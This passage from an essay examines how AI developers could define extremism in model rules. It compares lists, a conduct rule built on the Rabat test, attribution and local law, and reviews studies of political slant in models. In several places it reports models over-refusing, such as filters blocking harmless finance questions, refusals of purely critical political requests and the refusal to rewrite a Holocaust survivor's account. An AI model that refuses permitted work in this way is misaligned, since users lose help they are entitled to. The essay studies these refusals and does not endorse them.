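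The choice of definition often makes little difference. An ADL researcher told JNS, in *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*, that testers had shown models a magazine cover blaming Zionists for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and asked for talking points to support the claim. Many models supplied them, although the claim is false whatever one thinks of Zionism.

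But ADL's standard can conflict with a developer's. Models did worst when testers asked them to summarise documents, partly because they repeated hateful arguments without rebutting them. OpenAI's specification allows a model to summarise extremist text that a user supplies. A model could therefore lose points on ADL's index for giving a content moderator an accurate summary that its developer allows. The index measures how actively models challenge certain ideas, but a high score does not show that a model treats disputed groups fairly.

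### Three causes of a skewed answer

A model might refuse to translate a Uyghur exile's poem about East Turkistan for several reasons. Its training data may have linked that name mainly with terrorism, the developer may have deliberately trained it to avoid the subject, or a filter outside the model, added to satisfy one country's regulators, may have blocked the answer. The developer would have to fix each cause differently, and a user usually can't tell which one led to the refusal.

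The best evidence on training data comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They searched an open collection of Chinese web text that developers use for training, and found that 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of them.

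They then gave an open model, Llama 2, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other Chinese news about similar events had a weaker effect. Because the experiment changed the training text directly, it shows that such text can cause a slant, but it can't measure how much of the slant in a commercial model comes from state media, because developers don't disclose their full training data.

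Waight and colleagues also compared answers in the languages of 37 countries and found that models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The pattern is a correlation, but it appears in American models too. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus favoured Beijing more when researchers asked in Chinese instead of English. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an obvious reason to train for that result.

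The problem may be worse in languages with little online text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in a large web collection built for training models. That figure includes every government's outlets, so not all of it reflects Beijing's views. The paper also found that when models retrieved a country's state media during a conversation, their answers on territorial disputes shifted towards that country's claims. English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect. Web search can therefore introduce a slant that the model didn't have before.

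Other evidence suggests that the later stages of training matter more than the text a model first learns from. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small models before and after their developers turned them into chatbots. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably, to separate a real preference from a habit of picking the first name.

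Before the later training, six of the seven models were nearly neutral. After it, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China by average odds of about 18 to 1, and six of the seven models' answers about China had shifted as one would expect from the developer's home country. The pattern across companies is weaker than the result for Qwen, because it rests on only seven models and no other Chinese chatbot clearly favoured China overall. The early versions may also have had leanings that a multiple-choice question did not reveal.

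Bladon and Bent can distinguish the effects of the original training from those of what came later, but they can't distinguish a deliberate rule from annotators' unexamined preferences. In the Taiwan test, DeepSeek R1's written reasoning included the statement that "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle", which sounds like an instruction the model had learned. But a model can also pick up such phrases from official documents. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that it associates with alignment to the Chinese government. If the slant is inside the model, it will remain when someone downloads the model and runs it abroad, but that doesn't show whether anyone intended it.

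Filters are the easiest cause to identify, because they often return an error message. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) asked models about companies' annual reports. DeepSeek's service blocked five harmless questions about the finances of Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company, because the company's report quoted a speech by Xi Jinping. The service returned the error "Content Exists Risk". Such blocks were rare, and Chinese models' refusals of all kinds totaled only 18 in 23,736 attempts.

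Pan and Xu tried to separate the causes indirectly. If Chinese-language training data were the only cause, Chinese models should have refused much less in English. They refused somewhat less, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the gap between languages. The gap between models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so general technical weakness is a poor explanation. Pan and Xu think government rules are probably an important cause, but accept that their study cannot prove it.

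Liu and colleagues can also rule out the explanation that the Chinese models couldn't tell criticism from organising. When asked to classify requests instead of helping with them, three of the four correctly recognised 95% of the purely critical requests as involving no organising, even though their refusals often didn't follow that distinction. The experiment can't show whether training data, cautious developers or spillover from other safety training caused this mismatch.

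### Whether models follow their own rules

A developer's rule can also produce uneven answers without favouring any country. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts, 20 for each statement in rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its main measure is how often a company's model follows the company's own rules, as judged by another copy of that model. By this measure, Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

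These scores do not rank the companies' current models. The Anthropic rules date from 2023, and the Google rules come from Sparrow, a 2022 research project. A lenient judge can also raise its own company's score, although averaging the scores from three companies' judges gave similar results. The tests included OpenAI's rule on extremism, but the judges received it with its examples, which name only ISIS, so a good score on that rule would be little evidence of how a model answers about Hezbollah.

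Zhang and colleagues used AI judges to check answers against OpenAI's specification. Any two of the judges disagreed roughly 30% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet was stricter than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagging a problem in 48% of the answers, compared with about 36% for each of the others.

In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini approved the refusal, citing a passage that lets a model push back like a conscientious employee. Claude thought the model should have helped, because the specification makes an exception for transforming text that the user supplies. That exception also covers translating a militia's statement, so two judges could disagree about that request in the same way.

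Vague wording makes answers inconsistent. During training, one judge may reward an answer that another would mark down, so the model receives mixed signals. It may then rely on whatever associations it already has with a group's name. The developer may not notice, because very different answers can all satisfy a vague rule. For example, when a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model declined to explain how to make a gun. Some offered other safety advice and others simply refused, but every answer passed.

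More detailed wording can also cause mistakes. OpenAI's rule on imminent danger called for a disclaimer and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that the judges therefore failed answers explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could have saved the person's life. A detailed extremism rule could similarly make a model refuse to tell a civilian which road an armed group had closed, because the information came from the group.

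### A test of the extremism rule

A direct test would cover several disputed groups, such as Hezbollah, the PKK and Palestine Action, with ISIS for comparison. Researchers would ask a model to describe each group, translate a statement, argue the group's case, praise it, write recruitment material and raise money for its charitable work. They would repeat every request many times in English and in the languages of the people involved, including Arabic, Turkish and Kurdish.

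The researchers would also invent a group with Hezbollah's record, including its attacks, clinics and members of parliament, because swapping the names of real groups would not control for differences in their conduct. A model that helps Palestine Action more than Hezbollah, for example, may be responding to the number of people each has killed. If the model wrote the clinic appeal for the invented group but not for Hezbollah, Hezbollah's name or listing would be affecting the answer, not just its conduct.

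Researchers could then add one fact about the invented group, such as that the United States had designated it, that Russia had, or that nobody had. Small changes in wording matter too. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) inserted phrases such as "unprovoked" and "according to state media" into reports of killings to test whether models would label the event differently. The same method could show whether a loaded adjective affects a model's answer more than the violence itself does.

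Scorers should record whether the model helped fully, helped in part or avoided the task, and whether it called the group terrorist in its own words or cited a government. *XGUARD* (2025), a benchmark of extremist content, sorts text into attack planning, propaganda, tactical learning and recruitment, and these categories would help scorers judge what an answer could be used for. The scorers should come from different sides of each conflict and see the answers with the groups' names removed, because scorers from a single organisation would apply its definition.

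Researchers could look for the cause of any difference by running open models before and after chatbot training, and by comparing the developer's own service with the same model on an independent server. Closed models such as Claude and GPT would allow less of this unless the companies cooperated, but their answers would still show something about whose definition they use. If a closed model wrote the invented group's clinic appeal after reading that Russia had listed the group, but refused after reading that the United States had, it would be giving American designations more weight, even though its developer's published rule names no list.

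## Ways to write the rule, tested on the same requests

A developer that keeps a rule against helping extremists has to give the word "extremist" some meaning. It has six main options:

- leave the word undefined and let the model judge each case
- follow one authority's list
- count a group as extremist only if several independent authorities have listed it
- name no groups, and refuse certain acts whoever they would help
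- answer questions about a group's status by reporting who has listed it and who has not
- apply local legal limits, and tell the user about them

A developer can combine these rules. For instance, reporting who has listed a group only answers factual questions, so the developer still needs another rule for recruitment leaflets.

### The options side by side

The table applies each option to ISIS, HTS in November 2024, HTS today (it has dissolved, and its former members help run Syria), Palestine Action, and the "international LGBT movement" that Russia banned in 2023. That movement has no leader, so the translation request in its case is for a speech by a Russian gay rights activist.

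The second column gives the model's answer to a factual question. The other columns show which groups the model would refuse to help. The rows for lists assume that the model may translate a listed group's speeches and argue for its delisting, but may not praise it, recruit for it or raise money for it. Only the last row takes the law into account.

| Option | Is the group terrorist? | Translate its leader's speech | Argue for its delisting | Praise it | Write a recruitment leaflet | Write an appeal for money |
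|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's judgment | Yes for ISIS, unpredictable for others | Probably helps all | Might refuse ISIS | Refuses ISIS, unpredictable for others | Refuses ISIS, unpredictable for others | Refuses ISIS, unpredictable for others |
| One list (American) | Yes for ISIS, HTS in 2024 and Palestine Action | Helps all | Helps all | Refuses ISIS, HTS in 2024 and Palestine Action | Refuses ISIS, HTS in 2024 and Palestine Action | Refuses ISIS, HTS in 2024 and Palestine Action |
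| Three of four lists (UN, US, EU, UK) | Yes for ISIS and HTS in 2024 | Helps all | Helps all | Refuses ISIS and HTS in 2024 | Refuses ISIS and HTS in 2024 | Refuses ISIS and HTS in 2024 |
| Conduct | Gives no answer | Helps all | Helps all | Refuses praise for killing, whoever did it | Refuses ISIS, HTS in 2024, and Palestine Action if for raids | Refuses ISIS, HTS in 2024 if for fighting, and Palestine Action if for raids |
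| Attribution | Reports who has listed it | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Local law, disclosed | Reports any local ban | Might refuse the LGBT movement in Russia | Might refuse the LGBT movement in Russia | Adds Palestine Action in Britain, perhaps the LGBT movement in Russia | Adds Palestine Action in Britain, perhaps the LGBT movement in Russia | Adds Palestine Action in Britain, perhaps the LGBT movement in Russia |

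Every option that covers these requests would stop the model from recruiting for ISIS, and hardly any would stop it from translating a speech. The options differ most on a friendly poem about Palestine Action, which the model might write, refuse to write, or refuse to write only in Britain.

Present-day HTS and the LGBT movement are easy cases for every option except Russian law, though for the single-list option this depends on whose list the developer picks. If the developer picked Russia's, the model would refuse to praise gay rights activists in every country.

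### Leaving it to the model

Judgment works best when nobody has had time to decide whether a group is extremist. If a new group murders several people on Monday and a user asks for its recruitment leaflet on Tuesday, a sensible model can refuse without waiting for a government to designate it. The model can also recognise that a request to praise HTS means something different now that the group's leader has become president.

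OpenAI and Anthropic both leave room for judgment. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the spec as covering both "background values and explicit, legible rules". Anthropic goes further in Claude's constitution, where it generally prefers judgment to fixed rules.

But a model's judgment comes from its training, so the developer still influences the result. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that authority shifts towards the company as a model relies more on broad virtues and less on definite rules, because the company defines the virtues and decides which exceptions are justified. Similarly, if OpenAI leaves "extremist" undefined, its annotators and training data will supply a definition that nobody outside the company can read.

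That makes mistakes hard to challenge. A user who thinks Palestine Action is on the wrong list can find out who put it there and read the reasons, but there is no such decision to challenge when a model has absorbed hostile newspaper coverage of the group.

### Following one list

A single government's list is most useful for fundraising appeals, since a model can't trace where a donation goes and American companies have to comply with American designations anyway. Its main fault is that it applies one government's foreign policy to every user.

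Lists do have the advantage of being predictable. Anyone can look up whether a group is on the American list today, whereas two people may disagree about whether a paragraph incites violence. A developer that gives up lists should make up for the lost predictability by publishing examples of what its model will and won't write.

But a list is predictable only until somebody changes it. British courts have ruled both for and against the ban on Palestine Action, and in November The Jewish Chronicle reported that the Supreme Court had deferred its verdict. A model that followed the British list could change its answer about a poem after the next judgment, even if Palestine Action had done nothing new.

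Entries for individuals can also outlast the entry for their group. Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026) reproduces a UN notice removing three people from the ISIS and al-Qaida list on 24 October. One was Shafi al-Ajmi, a Kuwaiti cleric whose entry described him as a fundraiser for the Nusra Front, the earlier name of HTS. The UN had removed the group eight months earlier. During those months, a model that followed the list could have helped the group but not the man accused of raising money for it.

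A list also doesn't settle what the model should do. Two annotators can agree that the United States has sanctioned Palestine Action and still disagree about whether an essay on its court case praises the group.

### Counting several lists

Requiring several authorities to list a group is meant to stop any one government from deciding who counts as an extremist everywhere. If three out of four authorities must agree, neither Russia's listing of the LGBT movement nor Britain's listing of Palestine Action is enough by itself. The result depends heavily on how many listings the developer requires and which authorities it chooses.

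The next table counts listings by four authorities, as of 2025 for Hamas, the PKK and Hezbollah. For Hezbollah, a listing counts only if it covers the group's clinics, so the European listing of the military wing doesn't count.

| Group | UN | US | EU | UK | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| HTS, November 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| HTS, December 2026 | No | No | No | No | 0 |
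| Hamas | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| PKK | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Hezbollah's clinics | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Palestine Action | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| "LGBT movement" | No | No | No | No | 0 |

If the rule requires a group to be on at least two of the four lists, the model refuses to write fundraising appeals for Palestine Action and for Hezbollah's clinics. If it requires three, the model can write both appeals but still refuses the requests involving Hamas and the PKK. If it requires all four, today's model refuses only the ISIS request in this table.

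The last result is partly an accident of the UN list, which covers only people and groups linked to ISIS or al-Qaida, so Hamas and the PKK can never get a fourth listing. A developer that required unanimity out of caution would end up restricting its rule to one jihadist network.

If Russia replaces Britain, Hamas and the PKK fall from three listings to two, because Russia lists neither. A model that refuses only at three listings would then help raise money for both. Palestine Action and Hezbollah's clinics fall to one listing, and the LGBT movement rises to one.

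A developer also has to decide which of a government's lists to count. In January 2026, HTS, the group that Syria's president once led, was no longer on the American list of foreign terrorist organisations or the British list of banned groups, but it was still on both countries' sanctions lists. The UN and the EU also listed it. HTS therefore had four listings if the developer counted the American and British sanctions lists, and two if not. Under a three-listing rule, the model could praise HTS only if the developer left those sanctions lists out.

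### Why allied lists are not independent votes

Counting works best if each authority examines the evidence for itself. Suppose each of four governments lists one in every twenty harmless groups by mistake. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three of them list any given harmless group is about 1 in 2,000.

Now suppose that one government leads, and each of the other three copies its listings half the time and otherwise makes its own mistakes at the same rate of one in twenty. The chance of at least three wrong listings rises to about 1 in 37, more than fifty times higher. The error rates are invented, but the example shows how quickly copying removes the protection a count seems to offer.

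Real lists copy one another in this way. When the UN removed HTS from its list in February 2026, the British and EU entries that copied its listing were gone within ten days. The British foreign ministry (FCDO)'s *Sanctions Notice* (2026) defines a delisting under these rules as a removal "following a decision by the UN". When the UN amended three entries on 15 October, Britain amended the same three the next day, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 16, 2026* (2026).

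Political interests also influenced the UN's decision. In *UN Security Council removes Al Nusra Front and Hayat Tahrir from sanctions* (Massoud, 2026), Maya Ungar, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, said China hesitated less because of HTS than because it wanted influence over Syria's policy on Uyghur militants. The British and European sanctions entries also stayed in place while China bargained.

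A developer could reduce the problem by counting all entries that implement one UN decision as a single listing. El Masri and Phillips found that American listings strongly predict later European ones, so the developer should probably discount some other listings too, though nobody can say exactly by how much. A better test might be whether a second government, with no interest in pleasing the first, examined the evidence and agreed. But few governments publish enough of their reasoning for a developer to apply that test to hundreds of groups.

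So the number of lists that name a group is more useful as a warning when only one list names it than as proof that the group belongs in the rule.

### Refusing by conduct

A conduct rule does not need the count. A short version might read: "Do not write material that urges people to kill or seriously injure others, recruits people for violence, or raises money for it. This applies to every organisation." Under this rule, the model would refuse to write a leaflet calling for a massacre, whether on behalf of ISIS, a militia that no government had heard of, or an army.

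This version of the rule best suits a model used worldwide, because a user in Moscow and a user in London can both see why a call to murder is different from a pamphlet about gay rights. Its main fault is that someone still has to decide when words amount to incitement, though international human rights law has a test for that.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, requires states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred when it amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Countries have interpreted this duty very differently. In 2011 the UN human rights office held expert workshops in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago, and in October 2012 the experts met in Rabat, Morocco, to agree on recommendations. The result, OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), includes a six-part threshold for criminal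 incitement:

- **Context:** what was happening politically and socially when the person spoke
- **Speaker:** what standing the person or organisation had with the audience
- **Intent:** whether the speaker meant to incite the audience against the target group, since negligence and recklessness are not enough
- **Content and form:** how direct and provocative the words were, and what style and arguments the speaker used
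- **Extent:** how public and frequent the speech was, how many people it reached, and whether they had the means to act on it
- **Likelihood, including imminence:** whether there was a reasonable probability that the speech would lead fairly directly to action against the target group

According to the UN's later summary, *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), speech should be a criminal offence only if it meets all six parts. The violence doesn't have to happen, but there must be some risk of it.

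For example, a popular militia leader who tells an armed crowd during ethnic riots to burn a nearby neighbourhood tonight probably meets every part. A drunk teenager who posts the same sentence to eleven followers in a peaceful town probably fails the parts on speaker, extent and likelihood, but most people would still want the post removed.

### Adapting the Rabat test to a model

The Rabat test was written for courts, which judge what a known person has already said. A model gets a request before anyone has published the text, and may have little information about the person asking. It can judge the content well because it would be writing it. The request may reveal the intent and context, but the model usually has to guess the speaker's standing, the size of the audience and the likelihood of violence.

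If a developer required all six parts, its model would refuse almost nothing, because an unsent draft has reached nobody. The developer should instead have the model assess the text as if it were used the way the user describes. The model can then assume a real audience when the user asks for a speech to armed men outside a migrant hostel, and a theatre audience when the user wants the same speech for a villain in a play.

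It is reasonable to set a lower threshold for refusing a request than for convicting someone of a crime. The Rabat Plan distinguishes expression that deserves criminal punishment, expression that may justify a civil claim or administrative penalty, and lawful expression that still raises concerns about tolerance. A model could refuse a direct call to violence even when a court would acquit the speaker. It could help with harsh but lawful speech, perhaps adding context where a claim is false. Banning the user's account or calling the police should require much stronger evidence of intent and likely harm.

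The developer would also have to change what the test covers. The treaty provision concerns hatred of national, racial and religious groups, so it doesn't cover a leaflet urging people to murder judges or landlords. It does cover incitement to discrimination and hostility, which need not involve violence. A rule on violent extremism should cover violence against anyone and leave discrimination to a separate rule on hateful speech.

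*Must Violence or Hatred Actually Result?*, by Media Defence, a legal organisation that defends journalists, notes that courts in different countries have disagreed about how likely the harm must be. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, also joined the treaty with a reservation that it would not restrict free speech under this provision. Rabat can give a model good questions to ask, but developers still can't claim that it gives one agreed worldwide answer.

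The experts reported that real incitement often went unpunished while governments used laws with vague definitions against minorities. A model that declined to help Jehovah's Witnesses but missed a call to attack migrants would repeat both failures.

### The problem of armies

The conduct row in the table uses the strictest version of the rule, in which the model won't recruit for any fighting force, not even Ukraine's army. A developer could allow recruitment for national armies, but that would have included Assad's. It could instead refuse to recruit for any force, state or otherwise, that deliberately attacks civilians. This version is closer to what people usually mean by terrorism, but the model would have to assess each force's record, including in wars where the evidence is disputed. The developer could reduce this problem by publishing its assessments for the few wars that users ask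 about most. The result would be a kind of list, but it would be based on conduct and could include governments.

### Does a conduct rule let soft propaganda through?

Violent groups also recruit with material that contains no violence. ISIS, for example, published pictures of busy markets, road repairs and smiling children to persuade families to move to its territory. This is a serious objection to a conduct rule, and looking only at the words of the text can't resolve it. A rule that searched only for threats and calls to kill would let a model write a cheerful brochure about life under ISIS.

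The rule should also take a text's purpose into account. A brochure meant to bring people to ISIS territory is recruitment material, even if it only talks about bread. The developer can add that the model won't persuade people to join or fund an organisation while it is deliberately killing civilians. This is easy to apply to ISIS, because its killings meet every definition of terrorism compared in the previous sections.

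This addition makes the conduct rule depend partly on facts about groups. That seems acceptable, since a court would also ask who was recruiting. The rule still avoids the faults of government lists, because the model would have to point to killings by the group, so diplomatic pressure could not get the LGBT movement classed as violent extremist.

Some soft material would still get through. A user might ask for an affectionate poem about a dead ISIS fighter, say it was for private grief, and then post it. The poem might comfort one family and please a few sympathisers, but it gives them little they couldn't write themselves. The European Union's regulation on terrorist content would probably not apply to such a poem either. The danger is greater when a user asks for five hundred poems in different voices. That looks like a campaign, and the developer can treat it as one.

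Palestine Action is a harder test. The conduct rule lets the model praise the group's opposition to the arms trade, but leaves open whether praise for a raid counts as praise for violence. A developer could reasonably allow a poem about broken machinery and refuse one about the police officer whom an activist struck with a sledgehammer.

### Saying who has listed a group

Attribution tells the model how to answer when someone asks whether a group is terrorist, which a conduct rule doesn't, and the answer stays accurate when governments disagree. For Palestine Action, a good answer might say that Britain banned the group as terrorist in July 2025, that the United States sanctioned it in August 2026, and that its co-founder's challenge to the British ban is awaiting a Supreme Court ruling.

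The usual complaint is that this creates false balance. If a model answers a question about ISIS by reporting what various governments think, a reader could conclude that the group's massacres are a matter of opinion. Grok's answer about the Rohingya had this fault.

But the model only has to attribute the label, and it can state well-established conduct as fact. It should say that ISIS murdered and enslaved civilians, and then that the UN, the United States and the European Union have designated it. For Palestine Action, it should say that activists damaged factories and that three people were injured in the raid near Bristol, so the reader can see what the governments were responding to.

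The same approach applies when stating a designation alone would give it too much credit. For example, if a model's answer states that Russia has designated the international LGBT movement as extremist, it should also state that no such organisation exists and that the courts have used the ban to punish people for displaying rainbow flags.

The model also has to choose when to report that a government has not listed a group. This is worth mentioning when the government considered the evidence and declined to act, as nine European states did with the six Palestinian organisations. Naming many countries that have never considered the matter only makes the answer look balanced.

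Attribution works less well when the user wants a single label. A newspaper editor choosing between "terrorist group" and "protest group" for a headline may have no room to cite two governments and a court case. The model can offer both terms, explain the difference and let the editor decide.

### Adding local limits

Local limits let a developer keep one rule worldwide while accounting for the law where each user lives. They also protect users who don't know what the law forbids. Their main fault is that a developer can become a censor for any government that passes a bad enough law. OpenAI's clause on local law is meant to limit this risk by requiring disclosure and putting the company's human rights commitments above local law.

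The Rabat Plan sets a more detailed, three-part test for any restriction on speech. The restriction must have a basis in law, be necessary to serve a legitimate interest, and be proportionate. The law must be clearly and narrowly defined, and the restriction must be the least intrusive measure available.

Russia's ban on the LGBT movement fails as a rule because the movement has no members, so nobody can tell from the ruling who belongs to it. A developer could refuse to apply the ban and have the model help with the request, while warning users in Russia that they risk prosecution.

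Britain's ban on Palestine Action is a closer case. The ban is public and names a real organisation, so the remaining question is mainly whether it is proportionate. In *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Court of Appeal could not identify any suitable measure less intrusive than a ban, and noted that demonstrations against Elbit remain legal.

A model has many more options short of a ban than a government does. It can refuse a request for a single slogan and still translate an interview with the group's co-founder for a student. A model that refused to discuss the subject at all would discourage lawful speech that even the judges who upheld the ban expected to continue.

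With this filter, a company in San Francisco decides which national laws deserve its cooperation. Many people would be glad if it ignored the Russian ban but uneasy if it ignored the British one, and citizens of both countries might question its right to choose.

### What OpenAI's survey asked

One answer is to ask the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey of about a thousand people who lived in 19 countries and came from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. Everyone had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

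The participants, who didn't read the Model Spec, each saw between 5 and 20 invented requests on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their rankings. They also scored a set of criteria for a good answer and could write their own.

OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about the limits of speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. An extremism rule also largely concerns the limits of speech.

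Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its model may write political content on any subject for an unspecified or broad audience. Participants also wanted more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass targeting. It postponed a decision on whether to allow erotica for consenting adults, which participants had supported.

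The clarification helps with one of the six test requests, a general essay arguing that Britain should lift its ban on Palestine Action. The essay is political content for a broad audience, so the model should write it. That reasoning would not cover a leaflet designed to win over teenagers in one Leeds neighbourhood, because its audience is narrow.

### What a survey can settle

The survey contains almost nothing directly about extremists. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists the twelve parts of the Model Spec that inspired the survey's requests, and the extremism rule is not among them. OpenAI also says it is less likely to accept changes to rules with higher authority, and the extremism rule has the highest authority. So even if participants had strongly disagreed with the rule, the process would probably not have changed it.

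The 80% figure only measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI admits that another model might read it differently. OpenAI never showed participants its final proposals, so it can't be sure it understood their views. It also accepts that a process with so many automated steps may not give the rules enough legitimacy.

In the follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues turned the participants' criteria into scores and asked 982 people, most of whom had taken part before, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, while the scores matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. A combined ranking can therefore look fairly settled even when many of the people whose rankings it combines disagree.

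A survey is most useful for questions about how a model should handle a request, such as whether it should translate a militia's statement or write a poem for a dead fighter's mother. People can answer those without knowing the history of every armed group. A survey is a poor way to decide who is an extremist, because the answer would depend on how many Turks and Kurds, or Israelis and Palestinians, were in the sample. A majority might also choose to label an unpopular minority extremist.

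In 2023, Anthropic had about a thousand Americans propose principles for a model. Abiri (2026) reports in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that their text overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly 50% and put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on it showed less bias on nine social measures than one trained on Anthropic's text, and did as well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri, a law professor, criticizes Anthropic for publishing its 2026 constitution without mentioning the experiment.

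He calls the result 50% divergence, which may overstate the disagreement, because a principle that appears in only one text may be something the other authors never thought of. Still, the experiment shows that a company can train a working model on principles written by the public, so Anthropic can't say the idea is impractical.

### Naming human rights

Yuval Shany suggests using standards that governments have already agreed on. From 2013 to 2020, he served on the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty behind the Rabat test. *In Claude We Trust?* (Shany, 2026) points out that Claude's 2026 constitution never uses the words "human rights", although the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

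The constitution protects some of the same things, including privacy, equal treatment and political freedom. But Shany argues that it doesn't clearly protect others, such as personal liberty and freedom of religion. He considers this a serious gap because the system is used worldwide and many governments can't or won't regulate it well. He also wants the constitution to require that any use of the model in armed conflict follow the laws of war.

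Freedom of religion is relevant to an extremism rule. If the constitution named it, annotators would have a specific reason to prefer an answer that helps Jehovah's Witnesses with a newsletter over a refusal based on Russian law. A general instruction to be ethical could lead to the same choice, but annotators would have to work out why. Naming human rights would also give users a public text to cite when they complain.

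It would not end the arguments, because governments that support these rights in principle disagree about their limits, as the European and Russian courts did over the Witnesses. The rights to free expression and to safety can also conflict over the same leaflet. Rights are more useful here for excluding bad definitions, particularly ones that punish peaceful belief, than for deciding whether a factory raid is terrorism.

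### Authority the companies do not have

Abiri also objects, more broadly, that publishing a rule doesn't give a company the right to make it. He accepts that Anthropic has been unusually open and serious, but says no democratic body chose the values of a model that people use in dozens of countries. He wants public institutions to help write such documents and interpret them through real cases.

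Klaassen and Schroeder object to Anthropic's use of the word "constitution". In a state, different people write, enforce and interpret the law, whereas Anthropic does all three and can rewrite the text when it likes. They think the name gives the document the prestige of public law without the accountability.

Claude's constitution doesn't govern every version of Claude. Anthropic told reporters that models for the American military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution", and its court filings say that models for government use are less likely to refuse some requests. A government that has listed a group as terrorist may therefore be able to use a model with looser rules than the one available to the group's lawyers.

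These criticisms are fair, but a developer can't avoid choosing. If it deletes the word "extremist" from its rules, its model will still have to respond to a request for an ISIS leaflet. Copying a government's list is also a choice, because the developer has to decide which government to follow.

A company, like a printer or anyone else, may refuse to produce a call for murder, and few people would question its right to do so. Declaring whether a movement with voters, clinics and fighters is terrorist requires much more authority. A conduct rule leaves the company with fewer such declarations to make, which is another reason to prefer it.

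The company can at least let others check the claims that remain. It could publish its definition with worked examples about disputed groups, and tell users which rule led to a refusal. An outside body could hear appeals, as the Oversight Board does for Meta, and it should include people from the places where the groups operate. A Lebanese doctor could then complain to that body if the model refused to help raise funds for a clinic.
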